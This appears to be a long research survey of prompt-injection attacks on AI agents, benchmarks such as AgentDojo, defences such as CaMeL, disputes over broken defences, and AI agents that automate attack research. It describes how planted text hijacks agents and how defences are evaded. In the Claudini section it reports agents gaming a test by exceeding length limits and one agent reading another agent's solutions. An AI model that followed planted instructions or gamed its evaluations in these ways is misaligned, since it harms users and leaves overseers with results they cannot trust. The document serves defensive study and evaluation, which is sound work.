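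The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, compares the problem to SQL injection, in which a website pastes a visitor's words into a database command and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that by sending the command and the data separately. Nobody knows a reliable way to make a language model follow instructions in one part of its input and ignore them in another.

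Some attacks on agents don't use text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant. Another browser extension could fake a user's click and make the assistant read the user's email, documents and calendar. Training the model to resist planted text would not fix this, because the fault is in the software that checks the click.

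The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is revising its taxonomy of attacks to cover agents. In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues sorted attacks on generative models into violations of availability, integrity and privacy, much as researchers had sorted attacks on spam filters. They listed indirect prompt injection, their term for planted text, under all three. They also added categories for misuse and supply-chain attacks, but under misuse they listed only the general entry for prompt injection. The section on agent security took up less than a page, and no entry in the taxonomy was specific to agents. The nearest was "compromising connected resources", under privacy.

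On 9 November 2026 Vassilev and colleagues published a draft of the next edition, with comments due by 18 December. According to NIST (2026), the draft concentrates on attacks on "agentic SI systems" and gives them a separate index alongside the general one. ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the US administration's name for AI.) Both editions classify attacks by the type of learning method, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

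### What AgentDojo measures

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the test environment that most later work on injection uses. It simulates four settings in which an agent works, each with its own tools and made-up data. Each setting has ordinary user tasks and separate attacker goals, and the benchmark pairs every task with every goal.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Pairs |
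|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

In a typical pair, the user asks how many appointments they have today, and the attacker wants the agent to forward a security code from the inbox. The program places the attack text where an outsider could plausibly have written it and the agent will read it during the task. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the agent sent the security code. This avoids the unreliable judges that complicate jailbreak research. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too.

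They report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of pairs in which it completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is met.

The second measure matters because an attack can spoil the user's task without achieving anything else. Most models lost 10 to 25 percentage points of utility under attack.

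The main built-in attack is a fixed message telling the agent that it must do something else before the user's task. Against OpenAI's GPT-4o, it succeeded in 45.8% of pairs of user and attacker tasks with neutral wording, and in 47.7% when it correctly named both the user and the model. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate. When the researchers tried four fixed messages on each pair and counted the best result, the rate rose by about 10 more percentage points.

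### Why a low score says little

These messages are static attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues intended others to add adaptive attacks, but many designers of defences tested only against the built-in messages. The 2025 re-test of twelve defences showed how misleading such tests were.

A low score can also mean that the agent is incompetent. In 2024 the more capable models were easier to attack, because weaker ones often accepted the attacker's instructions and then failed to carry them out. One of the attacker's travel goals required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal details to the attacker. GPT-4o often did one of the two but never both, though a better model might. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) points out that AgentDojo can also give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary user request,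 which shows whether the agent can do it at all.

The choice of tasks also affects the score. Tool filtering, a simple defence, has the agent choose the tools it needs before it reads any outside text, then removes the rest. It cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5%, largely because many of the user tasks only involve reading, while the attacker's goals involve sending or changing something. The filter offers no protection when the tools for the user's task are enough for the attack too, which was the case in 17% of the pairs of user task and attacker goal. It also doesn't work when the agent has to read something before it can know which tools it needs.

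### CaMeL and one email

Tool filtering limits what injected instructions can make a model do, but the model remains just as likely to follow them. CaMeL, published in 2025 by a Google DeepMind team led by Edoardo Debenedetti, takes this idea much further. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the work between a privileged model, which plans the task without seeing outside text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools.

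Willison works through a request to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles it as follows:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the latest email, gets Bob's address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags, called capabilities, that record where the text came from and who may read it.
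3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which must return something in the form of an email address. The address inherits the email's tags.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the security policy for the email tool. In this example, the policy allows the message if the recipient is trusted and otherwise asks the user to approve it.

Suppose the email contains a planted instruction to forward the whole mailbox to an outsider. The injection may fully succeed against the quarantined model, but that model cannot send mail, and the program contains no forwarding step. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. Outside text cannot add a new action to the program, but it can influence which existing branch runs, for instance if the program sends a reminder only when the meeting is still on.

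A subtler attacker plants a false address for Bob. The program still follows the privileged model's plan, but it sends the reminder to the attacker. Willison's two models alone would not have prevented this, as he acknowledges. In CaMeL, the tags show that the address came from an untrusted email, so the interpreter stops and asks the user. This protection depends on the policy, which would still let the reminder go to the wrong person if the planted address belonged to another trusted contact.

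CaMeL makes an agent somewhat less useful. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) reports that a system with CaMeL completes 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. However, CaMeL's security claim covers every possible planted text, not just the ones somebody has tried. Like a certificate for an image classifier, the claim is precise enough that a single counterexample would refute it.

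### What the guarantee excludes

CaMeL controls an agent's actions but does not check whether what the agent reports is true. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation and one hotel's listing contains text that makes the quarantined model favour it, the agent can give a biased recommendation without breaking any rule. Debenedetti and colleagues had described this weakness of isolation in 2024.

The guarantee also assumes that some text is trustworthy. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the user's request, the developer's instructions and the output of some tools as trustworthy. If a user pastes a stranger's text into the request, the privileged model will read it. If the user asks the agent to do whatever an email says, the privileged model cannot write a useful program, because the steps depend on text it is not allowed to see.

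Someone has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper, which acknowledges that this is a burden and that users grow tired when they have to approve too many actions. They may then approve everything, including actions they should refuse.

Each policy also checks only a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that requires approval before an assistant disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long investigation. Their extension maps every possible path through the program and checks the rule before anything runs. It can also check that something eventually happens, such as closing every open ticket. It sometimes rejects safe programs because it simplifies loops.

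The strength of the guarantee also depends on the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that features inherited from Python, such as errors that change which step runs next, make it hard to prove where information can flow.

A looser copy of CaMeL's design may have none of its benefits. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified "CaMeL-style" check on the commands an agent runs, without CaMeL's interpreter or quarantined model, and found no clear reduction in successful attacks across five models. The paper says this result does not extend to every version of CaMeL.

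### When one agent instructs another

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether the guarantee still holds when several CaMeL agents work together. They built a system of three agents: a coordinator that takes the user's request, a database agent that looks things up, and a notification agent that sends emails and Slack messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to send the same data to an outside email address.

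The database agent and the coordinator followed their programs as they would have without the attack. The coordinator put the summary, including the planted text, into its request to the notification agent. The notification agent treats the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model treated the planted text as a trusted instruction and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data outside. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

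The agents had no security policies, so the experiment tested only control flow. A policy based on the address's source would probably have failed as well, since the address now appeared to come from a trusted request. A fixed list of permitted recipients could have stopped the email.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) mentions a similar fault within a single agent, where the software that assembles the model's input relabels a tool's output as an instruction from the user.

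Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and outside data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving agent's privileged model sees only the instructions. They tested it on an extended version of AgentDojo with five language models. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had just broken the setup with CaMeL on each agent separately, using one targeted attack, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited that weakness.

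Separate protection did stop a different attack, in which planted text has to make the database agent open a second, private database. The researchers tested this only five times, and five failures are compatible with the attack having a true success rate as high as 45%. The design is better evidence, because it never shows the planted text to the model that decides which databases to open.

### Training the model to resist

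The alternative is to train the model to tell its user's instructions from other people's. This could help where CaMeL does not. A model that ignores planted text would give an honest hotel recommendation, could safely follow a plan that depends on what it reads, and would not need to keep asking for approval. The developer would also train the model once, instead of writing policies for every new tool.

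However, training does not stop every attack. Willison argues that a method that stops 99% of attacks is a failure in security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. In the 2025 re-test, adaptive attacks got past MetaSecAlign and the other trained models.

Training against injection can also make an agent worse at ordinary tasks. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to small models with and without three kinds of this training. They included no real attacks but added attack-like phrases to about 30% of the tool outputs. The table shows how often each model's first step was a valid action and how often the model finished within the ten-step limit.

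| Model | Training against injection | Valid first step | Finished in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MetaSecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The results from the first steps are the most informative, because the models had then read only their instructions and the task. Models trained with StruQ mostly produced malformed commands, and those trained with SecAlign refused nearly half the time.

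Li and Zhao conclude that defence training "systematically destroys agent competence". Their figures don't support such a general claim, since the defence-trained MetaSecAlign did about as well as Llama 3 without that training. They also contrast a 99% timeout rate for Mistral after training with a 13% rate for Llama before it, but Mistral timed out on 49.5% of tasks even without the training.

A task counted as finished may not have been done correctly either. In every row, the shares of tasks that finished and that ran out of steps add up to 100%, so tasks that the agent finished but got wrong have no separate category. The untrained Llama 3 supposedly completed 86.6% of the tasks, although the best models of 2024, which were much larger, had solved fewer than 66%.

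Li and Zhao report that training weakened security too. Llama 3 refused 82.7% of 289 hostile prompts before SecAlign training and 26.7% after it. But many of these prompts resemble jailbreaks, such as a request for realistic hacking details for a novel. Injection training teaches a model to obey its user and ignore instructions from anyone else, so a poor score on hostile requests from the user is weak evidence of how the model handles planted text. The study shows that some published training methods can ruin a small agent, and that testing single answers would not reveal the damage. It did not test large commercial models.

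### What one success rate hides

An injection can fail because the model recognised it or because the surrounding software blocked the action. Han argues that a single attack success rate cannot tell a developer which of these happened, and proposes sorting attacks into four outcomes:

- The model refuses or does only the harmless part of the task.
- The model starts to comply and then stops by itself.
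- The model complies fully, but the agent's software blocks the action.
- The attack succeeds.

Suppose that two agents each face 100 attacks, and five succeed against each agent. In the first agent, the model refused the other 95, while in the second, the model refused 20 and the software blocked 75. The attacks have the same success rate against both agents, but connecting the second one to a new tool that the software doesn't monitor could let many more attacks succeed. Han's method records everything that passes between the agent and its model, so a tester can see where each attack stopped.

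As with jailbreaks, the success rate of prompt injection depends on how many tries the attacker gets. A stranger can send many emails to one user, or one email to each of many users if any victim will do. The system cards that laboratories publish with their models therefore need to state the number of attempts behind any injection rate, along with the attacker's computing budget and whether the attacker adapted to the defence. They should also state whether the rate applies to the model alone or to the whole product, including its filters and approval steps.

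## Checking published defences: the Sabre dispute and automated attackers

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote the re-tests of image defences in 2017, 2018 and 2020 and of language-model defences in 2025. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) counted more than 30 published defences and about a dozen unpublished ones that he had broken. The field has relied heavily on him and a few others to find out which defences fail. His post is about a defence called Sabre, and the case shows what checking a defence involves and why few people do it. More recently, researchers have begun to give some of this checking to AI agents.

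### Results that no defence could achieve

Sabre tries to remove adversarial noise by filtering and rebuilding each image before classification. Diallo and Patras (2024) published it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. Carlini pointed out two results in their paper that had to be wrong.

The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits when the attacker could change every pixel by up to half the brightness scale. Such an attacker can turn every picture plain grey, so no classifier can be right more than about 10% of the time. The 2019 guide that Carlini co-wrote had warned about this mistake.

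The paper also reported 83% accuracy without an attack and 94% with one. An attacker can leave an image unchanged, so accuracy under the strongest attack cannot be higher than accuracy without one.

A reviewer could have spotted both errors in the paper's figures without running any code. A similar paper, accepted by the same conference the year before, reported that attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time even when they could change each pixel by 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of 1 is enough to replace any picture with any other.

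### Three rounds of changes

Carlini's *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) traces Sabre's results to a bug in the code that Diallo and Patras released for testing it. Their test attacked the filtering step with BPDA, the approximate-gradient method from the 2018 re-test. Using BPDA where it isn't needed can weaken an attack. Carlini removed BPDA by editing one line, and Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to zero.

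Diallo and Patras replied that their first release had been incomplete, and they released new code. The new code rounds each pixel's brightness, a step the paper had not described. With the defence set for changes of 0.3, the usual MNIST budget, the code rounds to the nearest whole number, so every pixel becomes pure black or pure white. This time the attack needed BPDA to get past the rounding, but the test did not apply BPDA to that step. Carlini added it, again by editing one line, and broke the new version.

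The designers then said that Sabre needed a further adjustment to work on CIFAR-10. Carlini emailed them six times over six weeks to ask for the code or a description, and also asked the conference's programme chairs for help. He received neither the code nor a description, and published his findings on 6 May 2024, two weeks before the conference. Later that month the designers sent him a version with about 300 lines of changes, which he also broke after disabling one line.

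### The designers' side

According to Carlini, the designers left the rounding step out of the paper because it was not fundamental to their method and space was limited. Papers often leave out details, and Carlini accepts that researchers may introduce bugs when they tidy their code for release. But without the rounding step, Sabre had zero accuracy under attack. The paper should have described the step if the defence depended on it. Otherwise, the first break is still valid.

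They also said that accuracy was higher under attack because Sabre removed noise from the images, making them easier to classify. Carlini replied that, if so, submitting the original images would have been a stronger attack than the ones in the paper. The designers may have been right about what Sabre does to an image, but a test whose attacks help the classifier cannot measure how well it resists attack.

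Although six weeks may be too short to repair a complicated program, by then the designers were defending a different system from the one the reviewers had accepted. Under the rule Athalye and colleagues set out in 2018, each new version needed a new attack, and Carlini had to supply it himself.

### Why so few people check

People who design a defence also choose the attacks used to test it, and finding a stronger attack can keep their paper from being published. This can bias the results even when the designers are honest, because when an attack fails they have the result they hoped for and little reason to look for a bug in the test.

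Reviewers have no such stake, but they are volunteers with other work to do. Carlini thinks that Sabre's reviewers either lacked the necessary expertise or were too overworked to use it. Running a paper's code can take far longer than reading the paper. For *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues selected 211 papers on image defences with public code. They got the code for only 46 to run, despite spending a few hours on each failure. Most of the others needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers stress that this does not make the papers wrong, but nobody can check them quickly.

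Carlini and colleagues note that academics seldom regard breaking a single defence as a research contribution, so published attacks usually cover eight or more defences at once. Someone who has broken one defence therefore has a reason to delay publishing until they have broken several more, and readers may go on trusting the first in the meantime.

In his post on Sabre, Carlini estimated that hundreds, if not thousands, of people could break such defences, and he was surprised that dozens were not racing to do so. He offered to buy dinner for anyone who beat him to breaking the next one published at a top security conference. He also said that several people he respected had tried to talk him out of publishing the post.

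### Thirty papers and ten pitfalls

Reviewers at leading conferences also miss faults that are less obvious than Sabre's. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), Arp, Quiring and colleagues examined 30 papers that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware and network intrusions. The papers came from the previous ten years of the four leading security conferences. For the study, two reviewers checked each paper for ten common mistakes, and a third helped to settle disagreements. When in doubt, they chose the milder verdict.

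*Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the study, gives the share of papers in which each mistake was fully present.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data does not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
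| Lab-only evaluation | The researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The scores ignore practical needs, such as few false alarms | 33% |
| Spurious correlations | The model learns an accidental clue instead of the task | 20% |
| Inappropriate baseline | The researchers compare their method with too few others | 20% |
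| Inappropriate threat model | The researchers do not consider attacks on the model itself | 17% |
| Label inaccuracy | The labels contain errors or change over time | 10% |
| Biased parameter selection | The model's settings depend on the test data | 10% |
| Base rate fallacy | The researchers ignore how rare real attacks are | 10% |

Counting partial cases, every paper had at least three of these problems. Sampling bias affected 90% of the papers, data snooping affected 73%, and more than half had an inappropriate threat model. The table's figure of 17% for inappropriate threat models excludes partial cases, so most of the papers with this problem had dealt with part of it.

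One of Arp and colleagues' experiments shows how much such a mistake can matter. They trained malware detectors on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores, a mixture researchers can easily create by accident. One detector found 96% of the malware, but only 85% when the malicious apps also came from Google Play. Google Play's web address had been one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so the detector had partly learned to recognise where an app came from. Its overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, because ten of every eleven apps were harmless.

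Arp and colleagues chose the 30 papers to cover many topics instead of drawing them at random, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the whole field. They also asked 135 of the papers' authors for their opinion, and 49 replied. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, but they agreed with the reviewers about specific pitfalls only 63% of the time on average.

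### When the re-test is wrong

People who re-test defences also make mistakes, and a defence's designers have the strongest reason to look for those mistakes. In 2024 Jie Zhang, Carlini, Tramèr and a colleague reported cutting the accuracy of an image defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan to nearly zero. The defence combines predictions from several versions of an image at different resolutions.

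Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had exceeded its perturbation budget. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds. The program limited the change to each pixel to 8 brightness steps, but measured it from the previous round's image instead of the original, so the total could reach 20 × 8 = 160 steps out of 255. Fort ran the code and found changes of about 16 steps after two rounds and 24 after three, consistent with this error.

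Zhang agreed with Fort in December 2024, and Tramèr publicly called the error "an unfortunate mistake". Fort reports that attacks within the budget left the defence with more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes. That figure does not measure how much the error affected the original result, because Fort tested a considerably stronger version of the defence than Zhang's team had. It was also preliminary, and Fort is one of the defence's designers.

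Fort adds that some of the successful attacks within the budget changed what people saw in the pictures. At a lecture, he showed two altered pictures and a short list of possible labels to the audience, who mostly made the same mistakes as the model. Two pictures chosen by a designer are weak evidence, but Bartoldson and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about part of the CIFAR-10 test set.

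Comparing each finished image with the original would have revealed the excess at once. Fort found the cause by reading the attackers' private code. People who publish an attack should therefore release their code, as they ask designers of defences to do.

### AI agents against published defences

Breaking an image defence is easier to automate than most research, because a program can check the result. It only has to confirm that each altered image is within the budget and count how many the classifier gets wrong.

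AutoAdvExBench tests whether AI agents can do this work without human help. Carlini and colleagues had tried to run the code from the 211 papers to build this benchmark. It contains 51 real defences from the 46 papers whose code worked, since some papers had more than one version, and 24 exercises from a Google self-study course, whose creators had rewritten known defences to be as simple as possible. The agent receives a defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and has to produce altered versions of the images. The researchers suggest counting a defence as broken if its accuracy falls below half of what it was without an attack.

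The results below come from the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), except those for Claude Sonnet 3.7, which come from the earlier version.

| Attacker | Exercises broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

Because the exercises use defence ideas from real papers, much of the gap probably comes from the code. In the earlier version, the researchers divided the attack into four steps and recorded how far each agent got. Sonnet 3.7's results on the 51 real defences were as follows.

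| Step | Defences on which it succeeded |
|---|---|
| Make the defence take an image and return class probabilities in a usable form | 31 |
| Compute a gradient through the defence | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step gradient attack | 13 |
| Extend it to many steps | 11 |

Sonnet 3.7 failed to break 40 defences. It got stuck on 20 of them at the first step and on nine more at the second, before it could attempt an attack. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. A defence can therefore survive this test simply because its code is old or untidy.

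The agents also had trouble with the attacks themselves. When a defence's gradient pointed the wrong way, Sonnet 3.7 never found the correct workaround. Such misleading gradients were the main problem Athalye and colleagues had solved by hand in 2018.

Even a perfect attacker might score below 100%, because some defences in the benchmark use adversarial training, which does resist attacks. The researchers also warn that a successful attack does not settle whether a defence works, since they may have run a simplified version of it or used poor settings.

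The 37% result is for models available in 2025. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the project's public results page, lists no model newer than Sonnet 3.7. Opus 4 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.5 on the exercises but broke more than twice as many real defences. Newer models would therefore probably score higher on real code too, but measuring by how much would require a new run.

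### Agents that improve attack algorithms

A related experiment did use models from 2026. In *Claudini* (2026), which first appeared in March, researchers had AI agents develop better algorithms for attacking language models. An agent starts with more than 30 published algorithms, most of them descended from GCG, and a program that scores new ones within a fixed computing budget. It studies the earlier results, writes a new algorithm, tests it and repeats, usually about 100 times. The agent writes the program that searches for attack texts, not the texts themselves, and that program needs white-box access to the target.

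One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that checks whether messages are safe. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6, developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers then tested them on 40 others. The best published algorithm succeeded on 19 of the 40 (48%), while Opus's best algorithms from two separate runs succeeded on 75% and 80%.

In another experiment, agents developed attack algorithms by trying to make smaller, unrelated models output random strings of tokens. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against the larger version of MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist such attacks. The best new algorithm succeeded in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best earlier one.

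The researchers compared four agents on the practice task. The scores below measure how far a model was from producing the required string, so lower scores are better.

| Source of the algorithm | Score on practice strings | Score on new strings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| Best published algorithm, after automatic tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
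| GLM-5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |
| Same published algorithm, before tuning | 3.78 | 4.02 |

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When Opus 4.6 started with only GCG instead of the full collection, its lowest practice score was 2.12, worse than ordinary tuning of the published algorithms had achieved. GPT-5.5's score worsened from 1.06 to 6.03. Both agents could still search the internet, and Opus found one of the missing algorithms there. Most of the improvement came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to restart a search that had got stuck. The researchers think a different set-up might lead to more original algorithms, but they have not shown this.

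The agents also sometimes gamed the test. Late in one run, Opus 4.6 stopped finding real improvements and began using attack texts longer than the rules allowed. Its practice score improved, but its results on new requests did not. In another run, GPT-5.5 noticed that a Claude agent was working on the same processors, read its solutions and tried to build on them. The researchers stopped that run and resumed it from an earlier point. Exceeding the length limit is much like the fault Fort found in human-written code, so an automated attacker's successes need to be checked by a program it cannot influence.

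The agents' reported advantage over people differs between versions of *Claudini*. The abstract of an earlier version reported a 40% success rate for the agents' algorithms against OpenAI's safety model, compared with at most 10% for published algorithms. In the later version, the figures are 80% and 48%, so the advantage shrank from at least four times to less than twice. Since the older algorithms also did much better, either the test conditions or the set of algorithms must have changed. Against MetaSecAlign, the new algorithms scored 100% in both versions, but the best result from an older algorithm rose from 56% to 82%. The 82% came from an algorithm that the researchers had tuned automatically. Comparing a new attack with badly tuned old ones exaggerates the attack's value, just as testing a defence with a weak attack exaggerates the defence's value. *Claudini* recommends comparing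 new attacks with well-tuned older ones.

### Should every defence have to pass an automated attack?

*Claudini* proposes that nobody should believe a new defence's claims unless it has withstood automated attack research. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Their argument applies most strongly to fixed programs such as AutoAttack. An agent that examines a defence's code and revises its attack after each failure works more like a human researcher.

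A successful attack is equally good evidence whether a person or an agent found it. Automated attempts in the first version of AutoAdvExBench cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model. At that price, designers would have little excuse for testing only with old attacks on default settings.

Results for prompt injection also support the proposal. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes an automated attacker for the tasks in AgentDojo. Five defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on an agent that used GPT-4o mini. The automated attacker succeeded more often against all of them except Progent.

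A pass is much harder to interpret, because the agent may have failed to run the code, or its collection of earlier methods may contain nothing suited to a new kind of defence. *Claudini*'s algorithms also need the model's gradients, so they do not directly test the controls that a system like CaMeL puts around the model.

The result also depends on how many rounds the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had three language models attack three others in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time in the first round. Over 15 rounds, in which the attacker could learn from earlier replies, the rate rose to between 7.9% and 16.8%. The three attackers together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, though they had three times as many attempts. A designer who was free to choose the test could pass easily by using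 one attacker for one round.

An automated attacker may also be too weak to test a defence properly. *APEX* (2026) proposes a defence for agents, and its designers tried AutoDojo on agents running DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It did little better than AgentDojo's original attacks, so they left it out of their reported adaptive tests as too weak to be informative. They disclosed this and said that the finding applied only to that attack and model. But if the rules had required only an AutoDojo test, a designer could have met them with an attack that APEX's designers had rejected.

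The dummy-class defences had shown that a new design can defeat a fixed test, so a required test would also need regular updates with newer agents and newly published attacks.

The proposal would be most useful if someone other than the designer ran the test. A conference could choose the agents, set the number of attempts and the computing budget, and check separately that every successful attack stayed within the threat model. It could also compare the reported accuracy with the highest accuracy possible at each perturbation budget. This simple calculation would have revealed the error in Sabre's evaluation without any attack. Designers would have to submit code that runs, which would also make their defences easier for people to test.
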